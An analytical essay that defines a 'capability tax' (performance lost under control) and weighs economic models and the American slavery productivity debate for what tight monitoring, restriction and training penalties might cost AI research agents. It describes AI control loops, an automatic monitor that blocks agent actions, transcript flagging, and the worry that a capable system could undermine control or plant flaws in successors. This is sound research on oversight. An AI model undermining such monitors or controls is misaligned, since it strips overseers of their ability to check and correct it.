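# Does coercive control lower performance on skilled work? The historical record and what it implies for AI

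## What a capability tax is and how control could cause one

Coercion means getting work by force or the threat of harm, or by making refusal worse than it would otherwise be. Slaveholders, serf-owning landlords, wartime factories and labour camps all relied on it. What they did was a crime, whatever it produced. Economists have separately studied how coercion affected the work itself. Companies that build AI now give part of their own research to AI systems, and because they cannot be sure how those systems will behave, they monitor them, restrict them and penalise them in training. If tight control made people's skilled work worse, it might do the same to the work of AI systems. But any damage to people's work might have been caused by things an AI system may lack, such as exhaustion, resentment or the hope of escape.

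How control affects performance depends heavily on the kind of work. An overseer on a cotton plantation could weigh each basket at the end of the day and see who had picked less than the day before. A laboratory director who watches a scientist read, type and sit apparently idle all day learns almost nothing about whether the scientist's ideas are any good. Research is therefore hard-to-monitor work, meaning that an overseer cannot reliably judge its quality from what they can see. It is also care-intensive, because it depends mainly on attention, judgement and goodwill, whereas cotton picking is effort-intensive, because it depends mainly on how hard and how long someone works.

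Specialists disagree about the quality of research even when they can read the finished paper. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two separate committees judged the same submissions in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Threatening researchers over verdicts this noisy may push them towards something other than good research, whereas the weight of a basket of cotton is at least related to what the owner wants. This is the reason to suspect that tight control lowers performance more in research than in a cotton field.

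### The definition

The capability tax is the share of performance lost because a worker or an AI system is under a given form of control, with the same task and the same resources:

capability tax = 1 − (performance under control ÷ performance without control)

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a computer. Suppose an agent solves 40 out of 100 research problems on its own, but 34 when a person must approve each experiment. The tax is 1 − 34/40, or 15%. If it had solved 44 with approval, the tax would have been −10%, meaning that the control had helped. This is quite possible, since a supervisor who stops bad experiments early may improve the result. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) uses the term "alignment subsidy" for the similar case in which making a system safer also makes it more capable.

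The phrase "capability tax" plays on an older one, "safety tax". *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) credits that term to the AI researcher Paul Christiano and defines it as the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values over an equivalent system that is not. Later papers use the term more narrowly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats "safety tax" and "alignment tax" as the same thing, the general performance that a model loses when developers train it further on safety data. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) calculates this loss as the score on a general test before safety training minus the score after it, which would be 6 points in the example above. The capability tax is instead a share, which at least allows a comparison between cotton output and test scores. It also covers any form of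 control, including forms that leave the model itself unchanged.

When the tax is expressed as a share of performance, zero should be the score that guessing would earn. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns about 25 points, so a fall from 75 to 50 is a third of the raw score but half of what the model achieved beyond guessing. The tax also depends on which resource is held equal. If every approval takes an hour, an AI agent with a fixed number of experiments may lose very little, while one with a fixed deadline runs fewer experiments and may lose a lot. Both figures are legitimate, but anyone who quotes one should say which resource was held equal. Whether a tax of 15% is acceptable depends on the harm that the control prevents.

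### Punishment, surveillance and restriction

Punishment is harming a worker after bad results, such as whipping her for a light basket or cutting her ration for a missed quota. Surveillance is watching the work. Restriction is limiting what the worker may do, including which tools she may use, whom she may talk to, and whether she may leave.

Punishment, surveillance and restriction could lower performance in different ways. Punishment makes mistakes worse for the worker. She may try harder, but she may also hide her errors and avoid any approach that could fail, which in research rules out most of the approaches worth trying. Surveillance changes what the overseer knows. A worker who knows she is being watched may shift her effort towards what the overseer can see, but if she doesn't know, and nobody acts on what they see, her work need not change at all. Restriction removes options, which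 can limit even a contented worker, such as a chemist who has no library in which to look up earlier results. Findings about one kind of control are therefore weak evidence about the others.

Historical cases rarely involve only one form of control. *One Giant Leap* (Hornbeck and Logan, 2025), an economic study of the end of American slavery, describes plantations where enslavers relied on the fear of severe punishment, monitored people constantly, kept them as far as possible from free Black people, and let nobody work without direct approval. Any output figure from such a plantation reflects the combined effect of these controls.

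AI developers use a different mixture of controls. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an automatic monitor that checks AI agents' actions before they run. In August 2026 the monitor made more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly one action in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A separate system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. The checking is surveillance and the blocking is restriction. The nearest counterpart to punishment is safety training, in which developers reward or penalise a model's behaviour to make it safe and compliant, though how similar the two are remains an open question.

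### Four measures of what work yields

"Productivity" can mean at least four things, and coercion can raise some while lowering others. The numbers below are invented and describe a year of work by two farm workers, one free and one coerced, who are otherwise alike.

| | Free worker | Coerced worker |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| **Output per worker** | $1,000 | $1,350 |
| **Output per hour** | $0.50 | $0.45 |
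| Wage, or food and shelter | $800 | $300 |
| Guards and enforcement | $0 | $150 |
| **Owner's profit** | $200 | $900 |
| Full cost of the work to the worker | $800 | $2,500 |
| **Output net of all costs** | $200 | −$1,300 |

Output per worker rises by 35%, but only because the coerced worker works 50% more hours. Output per hour falls by 10%. The owner's profit more than quadruples, mostly because he no longer pays a wage. The last row shows the value of the output minus what everyone, including the worker, gave up to produce it. The worker's cost is the lowest pay for which a free person would accept the same hours and conditions. The owner's spending on food and shelter is not counted as an additional cost, because the worker receives what he spends. By this measure, the coerced farm destroys more value than it creates.

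Free workers turn down jobs that pay less than the work costs them, which keeps an employer's costs roughly in line with a worker's. Coercion removes that check, and Hornbeck and Logan base their account of slavery on the resulting gap. Let *c* be the yearly cost that slavery imposes on one person, *r* what the enslaver pays for that person's labour, including the yearly cost of the purchase price, and *w* a free worker's wage. If enslavers and employers both take on labour until the last worker's output just covers what they pay for it, freeing one person lowers output by *r* − *w*, because a free person works less intensely. Costs fall by *c* − *w*, so the net gain is (*c* − *w*) − (*r* − *w*) = *c* − *r*.

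The algebra doesn't guarantee that this gain is positive. It would have been negative if enslavers had captured more value than the harm they imposed, and slavery would still have been wrong. Hornbeck and Logan object that economists who called slavery "efficient" treated the enslaver's accounts as if they covered the whole economy.

The choice of measure determines whether the capability tax is positive or negative. In the example, the tax is −35% when calculated from output per worker and 10% when calculated from output per hour. The hourly figure is the right one because the definition requires equal resources, and working time is a resource. It is still imperfect, because an hour at a brutal pace exhausts a person more than an ordinary hour. For an AI system, computing power is a resource much like working hours. If a controlled AI agent needs twice as many attempts as a free one to reach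 the same score, there is a capability tax.

### AI control and open-ended research

AI control means measures, usually monitoring, limited access and human approval, that are meant to keep an AI system's work safe even if nobody can trust its goals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of monitoring and intervention around a running system, and says the loop is especially hard to maintain when a capable system may try to undermine it. Safety training acts on the model's own dispositions, while AI control is meant to keep the work safe if that training fails.

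The work developers would like to control this way is increasingly research, much of which is easy to score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company repeats with every model it releases, in which Claude must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The result is a number, like the weight of a basket. Open-ended research has no such number. A researcher has to choose the question, decide what evidence would settle it, judge which results to trust and notice when an approach is a dead end. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an AI agent cannot complete these steps by raising a fixed score, since part of the job is deciding what would count as success.

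People try to measure skilled work anyway. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

One reason to hand such work to a system one does not trust is that there are too few people to do it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers holds back AI safety research, which has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces a working "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and a plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher could set its own research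 questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. OpenAI still wants it to work under human supervision.

The case for control is also strongest in AI development, because an AI system that helps build its successors could pass on a flaw or plant one. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers already use AI to oversee AI, so human operators may struggle to verify the oversight itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports both how much research AI performs and how well the company oversees its AI agents. According to IT之家, Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Developers therefore want to give AI latitude and also control it in the same work, but if the capability tax is large, that control would make the AI much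 worse at the work.

### The selection problem

The obvious comparison, between coerced and free workers, is a bad way to measure the tax because the two groups usually differ in more than coercion. Imagine a state that arrests its best engineers and makes them design aircraft in prison, where they produce 80 good designs. They would have produced 100 at liberty, and an equal number of ordinary engineers outside produce 60. Someone who compared the two groups would conclude that imprisonment raised output by a third, when it actually lowered it by a fifth. Economists call this selection, meaning that whatever decided who ended up under control also affected how well they would have worked without it.

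Selection can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction if the authorities coerce only people who were already struggling. Places can be selected too: slaveholders moved enslaved people to where cotton paid best, so a slave plantation and a free farm might differ in soil and crops as well as in coercion. Hornbeck and Logan partly address this by basing their figure for free farm income on free farms in regions where slavery also existed. This accounts for geography, but the farms may still differ in size and equipment, and the people in age and experience.

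A law that frees everyone at once gives better evidence, because the same people work first under coercion and then in freedom. But other things tend to change at the same time, as when American emancipation came with a civil war.

The effect of control looks easier to measure in AI systems, because an experimenter can run the same model on the same task with and without a control. Historians of slavery and serfdom have no comparison this clean. Records of ordinary AI use are harder to interpret. If a developer puts the tightest controls on the most dangerous or difficult assignments, tightly controlled agents will fail more often, but the controls may not be the cause. The choice of cases can also bias a comparison. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than its own researchers at 129 points in real research sessions, and its best model in April 2026 did so 64% of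 the time. But the company had chosen those points because the researcher had gone off course there, and it cautions that the comparison is not like for like.

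## Economic models of punishment, reward and supervision

Economists usually treat forced labour as one case of a more general problem. A principal wants an agent to do some work but cannot see everything the agent does, so he has to use promises or threats to make the agent choose to do the work well. Most of this theory concerns employers and employees, but since the 1970s several economists have applied it to slaves, serfs and children in factories. They give different reasons why control might harm skilled work more than unskilled work, and some of their models don't imply that it does.

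Barzel (1977), in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery*, begins with an owner who can watch everything at no cost. A free worker slows down or goes home when the extra money is no longer worth the fatigue. The owner gains nothing from a slave's rest or comfort, so he imposes whatever hours and pace leave him the most after feeding the slave. Forced workers therefore produce more than equally able free ones. This applies to building a clock as much as to picking cotton, since an owner who sees everything can order either. The models that bear on skilled work all drop this assumption of perfect supervision.

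### Anxiety and ill will

In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, Fenoaltea (1984) argues that effort-intensive and care-intensive work need different incentives, though every job takes some effort and some care. Threatening people with pain can make them work harder, but it also frightens them. Fenoaltea argues that frightened people are careless, so an owner who wants careful work does better to offer rewards. The explanation rests on arousal, a general state of alertness that fear and anger both increase. Fenoaltea cites research to support the claim that anger helps people at physical tasks but not mental ones, and an estimate that no more than 20 to 25% of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles, despite their training. The estimate is weak evidence because soldiers may hold their fire for reasons other than panic, such as to avoid giving away their position,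 and because a battle has little in common with a workshop.

A worker who hates his master may also break things on purpose, and the harm he can do depends on what he works with. Fenoaltea estimates that in 1860 there was about $600 of land, buildings, animals and equipment for each enslaved person in the American South. Most of this was land, which is hard to damage. Only about $200 was vulnerable, a quarter of the price of an average slave. In a Roman vineyard, the vines that one man could tend had cost roughly five times his own price to establish. Even allowing for four dependants per worker, that is about one labourer's price per enslaved person, so a resentful vineyard worker could do his owner far more harm than a resentful cotton picker.

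The historical division of jobs between free and unfree workers fits this theory in part. At the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled pick-men who cut it from the seam were all free. Fenoaltea points out that the best arrangement of oars on a galley needed skilled oarsmen, which gave fleets a reason to use free crews even though rowing seems well suited to forced labour. The gold mines of the Chocó, in Colombia, fit less easily. Owners there freed many of their slaves, which he would expect in care-intensive work but not in mining. He argues that these miners separated gold from loose deposits instead of hacking it out of rock, and that this takes care. He may be right, but a theory cannot fail if its author decides which jobs are care-intensive after learning how owners treated the workers, so a fair test would have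 to classify the jobs first.

Rauh and Seccia's *Agency and Anxiety* adds anxiety to a standard principal-agent model, assuming that a little anxiety improves performance and a lot harms it. Strong incentives can then make people perform worse, but a profit-maximising employer never offers incentives that strong. If that is right, anyone who studies only profit-seeking owners will find few cases in which fear ruined skilled work, because those owners would have avoided it. Such cases should be more common where the people who punished workers did not bear the resulting losses, or misjudged them.

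### Punishment by mistake

What an owner can find out about a slave's work may also give him a reason to give up punishment, separate from fear. Dari-Mattiacci, in *Slavery and Freedom*, uses this idea to try to explain why masters in ancient Rome whipped field hands but often rewarded slaves who ran shops and estates. In the model, a slave either works or shirks, and the master sees only an imperfect sign of which, such as the yield of a field or the volume of sales.

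Let *q* be the probability that the sign is correct, and *e* the cost of working to the slave. If he shirks, the master punishes him with probability *q*. If he works, the master punishes him by mistake with probability 1 − *q*. Working therefore lowers his risk by 2*q* − 1, and he will work only if the punishment multiplied by that difference is at least *e*. The smallest threat that succeeds is

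*e* ÷ (2*q* − 1)

and the same formula gives the smallest reward that succeeds. Suppose that *e* is 100 units of discomfort, and compare a task that the master judges correctly 95% of the time with one that he judges correctly 55% of the time, which is barely better than tossing a coin.

| | Right 95% of the time | Right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Size of threat or reward needed** | 111 | 1,000 |
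| How often the master punishes | 5% | 45% |
| **Average punishment** | 5.6 | 450 |
| How often the master pays a reward | 95% | 55% |
| **Average reward** | 106 | 550 |
| Average reward ÷ average punishment | 19 | 1.22 |

When the master judges well, an effective threat costs him little because he seldom has to carry it out, whereas he has to pay a promised reward almost every time. He will therefore prefer the threat unless a unit of punishment costs him more than 19 times as much as a unit of reward. Punishment does cost him something, since an injured slave works less, and when a slave dies the master loses the purchase price and the training. When the master judges badly, the threat has to be nine times larger and he carries it out nine times as often, so he switches to rewards once a unit of punishment costs more than 1.22 times as much as a unit of reward. Because the threat makes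 everyone work, everyone he punishes has done the job.

The last row of the table never falls below 1, however badly the master judges. Rewards are therefore cheaper only when the master has poor information and harming the slave costs him more than rewarding the slave. Dari-Mattiacci expects harm to cost more than reward for slaves who had a high market value or a business that would suffer without them. The model also assumes that the master pays what he promised, which a slave had good reason to doubt because everything he saved legally belonged to his master.

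The need for costly punishment comes from assuming that the master is equally likely to mistake work for idleness and idleness for work, which suits research badly. Suppose a diligent scientist makes a discovery in 10% of years and an idle one in 1%. A reward for discoveries has to be worth 100 ÷ 0.09, or 1,111 units, but the employer pays it to the diligent scientist in only one year out of ten, an average of 111 a year. A punishment for discovering nothing would have to be just as large, and he would inflict it on the diligent scientist in nine years out of ten, an average of 1,000 a year. The reverse is true of a night watchman who prevents theft on 99% of nights when he stays awake and 90% when he sleeps. If he stays awake, punishment for thefts averages 11 units a night, while a reward for quiet nights averages 1,100.

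In *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments*, Madsen, Williams and Skrzypacz (2025) reach a similar conclusion about modern jobs. They find that employers should motivate people in "star" roles mostly with large rewards for success, and people in "guardian" roles mostly with severe punishment for failure. Most research is closer to the star role, because hard-working people often fail at it. On these figures, it would be cheaper to motivate the scientist with a reward, even if each unit of punishment cost the employer far less than a unit of reward.

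In Dari-Mattiacci's model, the slave works exactly as well under a threat as for a reward, so the capability tax is zero unless threats become so expensive that the master gives up on them. Poor information raises the master's costs and the slave's suffering. Fenoaltea, by contrast, expects rewards to make the work itself more valuable. Both would predict that the manager of a Roman estate gets rewards and the field hands get the whip, so that pattern alone is not evidence for one over the other.

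### Guns and the outside option

In the models so far, the worker could not refuse the job. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, ask how employers get people to accept terms they would otherwise refuse. The employer in their model buys "guns", which stand for anything that makes refusal worse, including armed guards, confiscated identity papers and a court that favors him. He then offers the worker a contract with a wage for success and a punishment for failure. If she refuses, he inflicts harm *g* on her, equal to the amount of guns he has bought, and she escapes to her outside option, worth *ū*. Refusing is therefore worth *ū* − *g* to her, and she accepts any contract worth at least that much. She then chooses her effort, *a*, the probability that the work succeeds. The employer sees the result but not the effort.

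In this model, coercion and effort rise together because each makes the other more valuable to the employer. Each unit of guns lets him cut the worker's wage for success by one unit. He pays that wage only when the work succeeds, so the average saving is *a*, the probability of success, and guns are worth more to him the harder she works. Lower wages also make each success more profitable, so he writes a contract that gets more effort out of her.

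In symbols, he chooses *a* and *g* to maximise

*Pxa* − *a*(1 − *a*)*c*′(*a*) − *ac*(*a*) − *aū* + *ag* − *ηχ*(*g*)

Here *Px* is the value of a success, *c*(*a*) is the worker's disutility from effort, and *c*′(*a*) is the rate at which that disutility rises with effort. The three terms with minus signs after *Pxa* sum to the employer's expected wages without guns. The term *ag* is the reduction in wages due to guns, and *ηχ*(*g*) is the cost of the guns, with *η* as their price.

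Suppose a success is worth 1.5, the outside option is worth 0, effort costs the worker −ln(1 − *a*) − *a*, and guns cost *ηg*²/2.

| Price of guns | Effort | Guns | Wage for success | Employer's profit | Worker's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guns available | 0.47 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.54 | −0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.70 | −1.05 |

The formula would give a negative wage in the last row. The model does not allow this, because the worker has nothing to pay with, so the row uses a wage of zero.

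The efficient level of effort is 0.60, where the value of a little more output equals the burden on the worker of producing it. Without guns, effort is below that level because the employer cannot see effort. He motivates the worker partly by threatening to punish failure, and he has to pay her for accepting that risk. When guns are cheap, effort rises above the efficient level. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that coercion always raises effort in their model and always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker. At a gun price of 1, for example, the employer gains 0.13 and the worker loses 0.55. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this may explain the high output that economists have reported for slave plantations, but they deny that such output made slavery efficient.

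The result depends on effort being hidden from the employer. If he could dictate effort, he would choose 0.60 with or without guns, and the guns would only move money from the worker to him. The model also leaves little room for a capability tax, because success depends only on how hard the worker tries. In Fenoaltea's account, by contrast, a coerced worker can try as hard as an uncoerced one and still do the job worse.

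A better outside option benefits the worker directly and also leads the employer to buy fewer guns. If it rises from 0 to 0.2 while guns cost 1, the employer has to offer her more. Effort becomes more expensive to him, so he settles for less of it. He then pays for success less often, so he buys fewer guns. Effort and guns both fall to about 0.52, and her welfare rises by 0.23, which is more than the 0.2 improvement in her outside option.

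Chwe (1990) argues in *Why Were Workers Whipped?* that threatening pain can be rational, and that the people who suffer it are those with poor alternatives. Chwe uses this to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child workers but not adults. An adult with another offer would leave a mill that beat him, unless the wage made up for it, while a child usually had no other offer. The explanation is plausible, but children were also less able to hit back, and a model about alternatives cannot rule out that this was the reason.

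Chwe's model takes the worker's alternatives as given, so no contract can leave her worse off than refusing it would. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that coercion in that model typically raises efficiency. They reach the opposite conclusion because, in their own model, the employer spends resources on making refusal worse. Their assumption surely fits slavery and serfdom better, since few slaves chose the plantation over other offers, and patrols and fugitive laws existed to make leaving worse.

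### Skills that attract coercion

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coercion can discourage workers from learning skills. Suppose the worker decides whether to learn a skill before the employer decides how many guns to buy. In the example above, with guns at a price of 1, a skill that raises the value of a success from 1.5 to 1.8 also gives the employer more reason to coerce her. He increases his guns from 0.55 to 0.60, and her welfare falls by about 0.04, so she would refuse the training even if it were free. For the same reason, she would gain from making his equipment less productive, so coerced workers in the model have a motive for sabotage even if they feel no anger.

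If a skill is useful only elsewhere and improves her outside option by 0.2, it is still worth 0.23 to her. Most skills raise both her outside option and her value to her employer. According to Proposition 5 of the paper, coercion leads the worker to learn less of a skill that adds more to her value to her employer than to her outside option, and more of a skill that adds more to her outside option. A coerced mechanic should be keen to learn a trade he could practise in the next town, but slow to learn the peculiarities of his master's machines.

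Coercion has the opposite effect on the employer's incentives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also show that it makes him invest more in anything that raises the worker's productivity by more than it raises her outside option, because he can keep more of the gain. A coerced workforce may therefore be well trained in what the employer knows how to teach, but it will have fewer of the skills that people learn only if they want to, and skilled work may depend heavily on these.

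Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this could explain, without reference to anxiety, why slavery was rarer in care-intensive work. They have to assume that care-intensive jobs are the ones in which workers need many skills that are useful mainly to their present employer. That seems right for the manager of a particular estate but doubtful for a chemist, who could use most of what she knows in any laboratory. But if guards prevent her from moving to another laboratory, even her chemistry is useful only to her captor, and she has the same reason to stop learning it.

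### Work that nobody measures

In all of these models, the worker produces one thing. Skilled workers usually produce several, and their employers can measure some much better than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate the problem with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever was on the test. Both could be right, because an incentive affects how a worker divides her attention as well as how hard she works.

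In their main model, a worker divides her effort among several tasks, and how burdensome she finds the work depends only on her total effort. The employer has imperfect measures of some tasks and perhaps none of others, and he bases her pay on those measures. If he pays more for one task, she shifts effort to it from the others.

A hypothetical laboratory assistant works ten hours a day for a fixed salary, spending five hours running experiments and five checking them. Unchecked experiments are worthless, so we can model the value of her day as the product of the two figures, 5 × 5 = 25. The director then starts paying her for each experiment. She now works twelve hours and spends eleven of them running experiments, and the value of her day falls to 11 × 1 = 11. The scheme looks successful to anyone who counts hours or experiments, but the value of her work per hour has fallen by 63%, which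 is the capability tax.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no performance pay, even when the employer can measure part of the job well. More generally, the harder one part of a job is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be on every part that competes with it for the worker's time. They think this is why a publication might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter by salary. Another remedy is to split the job, giving one person the easily measured work, with strong incentives, and someone else the rest. This could work for the laboratory assistant if a colleague on a fixed salary took over the checking. It would be harder where people learn what to check by doing the experiment.

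Their theory is about pay, but whipping a worker for a light basket directs attention to the basket's weight just as paying for a heavy one does. The damage comes from attaching a strong incentive to an incomplete measure. If an owner replaced the whip with an equally strong bonus for the same measure, the workers would be less miserable but would still neglect the same tasks.

Restriction does better than punishment in this theory. An employer can get more of an activity by rewarding it or by taking away the alternatives, and Holmstrom and Milgrom find that he should restrict private business during working hours most tightly where performance is hardest to measure. He can let a salesman on commission run a few errands, because every hour away from customers costs the salesman money. An official on a fixed salary loses nothing by leaving his desk, so his employer forbids it. Strict rules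 therefore go with weak incentives, which counts against the idea that every kind of control harms work that is hard to monitor. But these rules stop people from doing things outside their job. A rule against discussing results with colleagues takes away part of a scientist's job, and the theory gives no reason to expect that to help.

A fixed wage also works only if the worker will do a fair amount without further incentive. Many employees will, out of interest, habit or pride. A person held by force has much less reason to, so a slaveholder could not solve the problem just by stopping the whippings and asking for good work.

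### Telling the models apart

If an owner of skilled workers replaced punishment with an equally strong reward for the same visible results, Fenoaltea would expect the quality of the work to improve. In Dari-Mattiacci's model, the quality would stay the same and only the cost to the owner would change. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's, workers would still neglect whatever the owner does not measure. Only Fenoaltea's prediction depends on how the workers feel. The other two models assume only that workers have their own aims and that the owner cannot see everything, so they are easier to extend to agents that may not feel fear.

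The models also differ on what better surveillance would do. If masters rewarded skilled slaves because they could not judge the work, then masters who learned to judge it should have gone back to threats. In the table above, raising accuracy from 55% to 95% cuts the average punishment from 450 units to under 6. Fenoaltea would expect masters to keep offering rewards, because fear makes a craftsman careless however well his master understands the craft. For Holmstrom and Milgrom, strong incentives of either kind become safe if the new measures cover the whole job, but results may get worse if they cover only the part that was already visible.

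Fear and misdirected attention should fade within weeks or months after the control that caused them ends. Skills take years to learn, so if coercion lowers performance by discouraging learning, the first people freed will work much as they did before, and the improvement will come later, mostly from those who trained in freedom. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model also predicts that people still under coercion will favour skills they could take with them if they left. Broken tools are harder to interpret because resentful and calculating workers might both break them, though resentful workers would do so even when they gained nothing.

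Emancipation ended whipping and improved workers' outside options at the same time, so a rise or fall in output afterwards fits several of these models. Records of quantity alone do little to distinguish the models, because a coerced worker can produce more under any of them. Records of quality from before and after a change in control, such as counts of rejected parts or ruined vines, would help most, but they are much rarer than records of quantity.

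## Cotton plantations in the American South

The strongest evidence that coercion can raise output comes from American cotton. Olmstead and Rhode (2008), in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, calculate that the cotton crop grew by 6.6% a year between 1800 and 1860, about 2.4 percentage points faster than the enslaved farm workforce in cotton-growing counties. Enslavers profited from this, and most economists now accept that output per enslaved person was high. They still disagree about how much of that output was due to force and whether to call it "efficient".

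### Gangs and scales

Enslavers supervised hoeing and picking in different ways. For hoeing, many used gangs. Baptist (2016), in *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor*, describes the method using the account of Charles Ball, whom a slave trader marched in chains from Maryland to South Carolina in 1805. The overseer split some 170 people into groups of about a dozen, each under a captain. The overseer made a fast worker lead along the first row, and everyone else had to keep up. He then had to drive only the leader, because anyone slower left a visible gap in the line. One Tennessee planter had rows 550 yards long, so a single overseer could watch scores of people and whip a straggler in front of all of them.

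People picked cotton individually rather than in a line, so enslavers weighed each person's cotton to see who was slow. *Slave Productivity in Cotton Picking* (Olmstead and Rhode 2020) describes account books with a line for every picker, which planters could buy preprinted from 1847. Absentee owners used the books to check on their overseers, and resident owners used them to compare each person's picking with that person's past performance. Hornbeck and Logan cite the 1849 narrative of Henry Bibb, who had escaped from slavery. Bibb described an enslaver who offered prizes for the most cotton picked and punished anyone who later fell below the weight they had picked in the contest.

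Picking cotton was easy to monitor, but it took skill. A clumsy picker pricked her fingers and pulled leaf and stem into the bag. On his first day, Ball watched women and children outpace him, and he concluded that a man who first saw a cotton field at 25 would never become a really fast picker. Coercion suited this skilled work because owners could measure nearly everything they wanted by weighing the cotton.

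### Fogel and Engerman's estimates

In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that slave plantations were more efficient than free farms. They used a sample of more than 5,000 farms from the census that covered the 1859 harvest. For each group of farms, they calculated total factor productivity, which is the value of output divided by a weighted combination of labour, land and capital. They gave labour a weight of 0.58. If two farms use the same labour, land and capital but one produces 20% more, its total factor productivity is 20% higher.

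*Wait a Cotton Pickin' Minute!* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2007) reports that Fogel still maintained three decades later that total factor productivity was 39% higher on plantations with gangs than on free farms. He also maintained that people in gangs were over 70% more productive than free farmers or enslaved people on small plantations. He thought people in gangs worked fewer hours than free farmers but much harder per hour.

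The 39% and the 70% are roughly the same finding. If each hour in a gang contained 76% more work than an hour on a free farm, and nothing else differed, the index would show an advantage of 39%, because 1.76 to the power of 0.58 is 1.39. On Fogel's own explanation, then, the plantations' advantage came entirely from extracting more work per hour, which the index recorded as efficiency because it does not measure exertion. The capability tax would be about −76% per hour and zero per unit of exertion.

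Other economists attacked both the figures and their interpretation. Gavin Wright pointed out that 1859 was an exceptionally good year for cotton and a rather poor one for northern farms. Paul David, Peter Temin and others objected that land quality varied and that the sample might be unrepresentative. They also argued that Fogel and Engerman had missed the defining feature of slavery, that people could not choose how to work or what to consume. Comparing rations with free workers' diets cannot measure that loss. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that enslavers kept about half of what enslaved people produced, whereas Fogel and Engerman had put the share at 10% and compared it favourably with ordinary taxes.

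The efficiency estimate also depends on how women's labour is counted. Fogel and Engerman treated a woman's labour as 70 to 78% of a man's, which makes the plantation's workforce look smaller and its output per unit of labour larger. Wright recalculated the comparison with every worker aged 15 to 64 counted equally, and only middle-sized plantations in the Southwest kept any advantage. Picking records suggest that women should count for more than Fogel and Engerman assumed, at least for the harvest. In 755,005 daily entries from 140 plantations, Olmstead and Rhode find that women picked about 2% more than men before 1840 and 7 to 11% less afterwards. But men did most of the ploughing and hauling, so equal weights may overstate women's labour.

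In the same records, plantations with twice as many pickers got roughly 9 to 13% more cotton per picker per day. People picked individually, so gangs cannot explain this difference. The cause could be better land, better seed or stricter overseers, and it, rather than gangs, may also account for part of the large plantations' advantage in other work.

Ransom and Sutch's work on the years after emancipation suggests instead that output was high under slavery because enslavers made more people work for longer. They estimate that hours of work fell by 40 to 55% among Black women and by 15 to 20% among Black men once they were free, and they attribute the fall in southern farm output mainly to this rather than to war damage. If they are right, much of what coercion added was hours of work, and a free person may have produced nearly as much per hour as an enslaved one. If Fogel is right, coercion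 raised output per person mostly by forcing a faster pace, so output per hour was higher too.

### Why picking rates quadrupled

The efficiency debate relied on comparisons of farms in a single year. A later dispute, about change over time, comes closer to isolating the effect of punishment. Olmstead and Rhode used records from 142 plantations, with 704,800 daily entries for about 6,200 people, to show that the amount an enslaved person picked in a day roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1862. Nobody had invented a working harvesting machine, so either the cotton had become easier to pick or enslavers had found ways to make people pick faster.

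Olmstead and Rhode argue that the main cause was better seed. Georgia Green Seed, the usual variety in the colonial period, yielded poorly and was hard to pick. In the nineteenth century, planters brought in cotton from Mexico with larger bolls, the pods that hold the fibre, and bred it for local conditions. An earlier historian, Franklee Whartenby, estimated from a limited set of records that daily picking averages rose from 50 or 60 pounds to between 125 and 150 when the Petit Gulf variety arrived in the late 1820s.

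The historian Edward Baptist accepts the fourfold rise but attributes it mainly to torture. In *Correcting an Incorrect "Corrective"*, he summarises the system that survivors of slavery described. An enslaver set each person a minimum weight of cotton, had them whipped if they fell short, and raised the minimum if they exceeded it. People therefore had to keep finding faster ways to use their hands. Baptist allows that better seed was probably part of the reason for the rise, but only part.

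Baptist gives three reasons to doubt that better seed explains the rise in picking rates. Plantation account books record what people picked but not which seed the owner planted, and some of the praise for new varieties came from planters who sold them. British officials took American seed, gins and even planters to India but could never compete without American slavery. And picking rates seem to have stopped rising after 1865, even though scientific plant breeding was just beginning.

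The first criticism is fair, since it means the argument for seed depends on timing and on what planters wrote. The Indian comparison is weaker. Olmstead and Rhode describe how growers had to adapt upland cotton, the main American type, to each new climate, at first because frost killed the plants before they ripened. A variety bred for Mississippi might well have failed in India regardless of who picked it.

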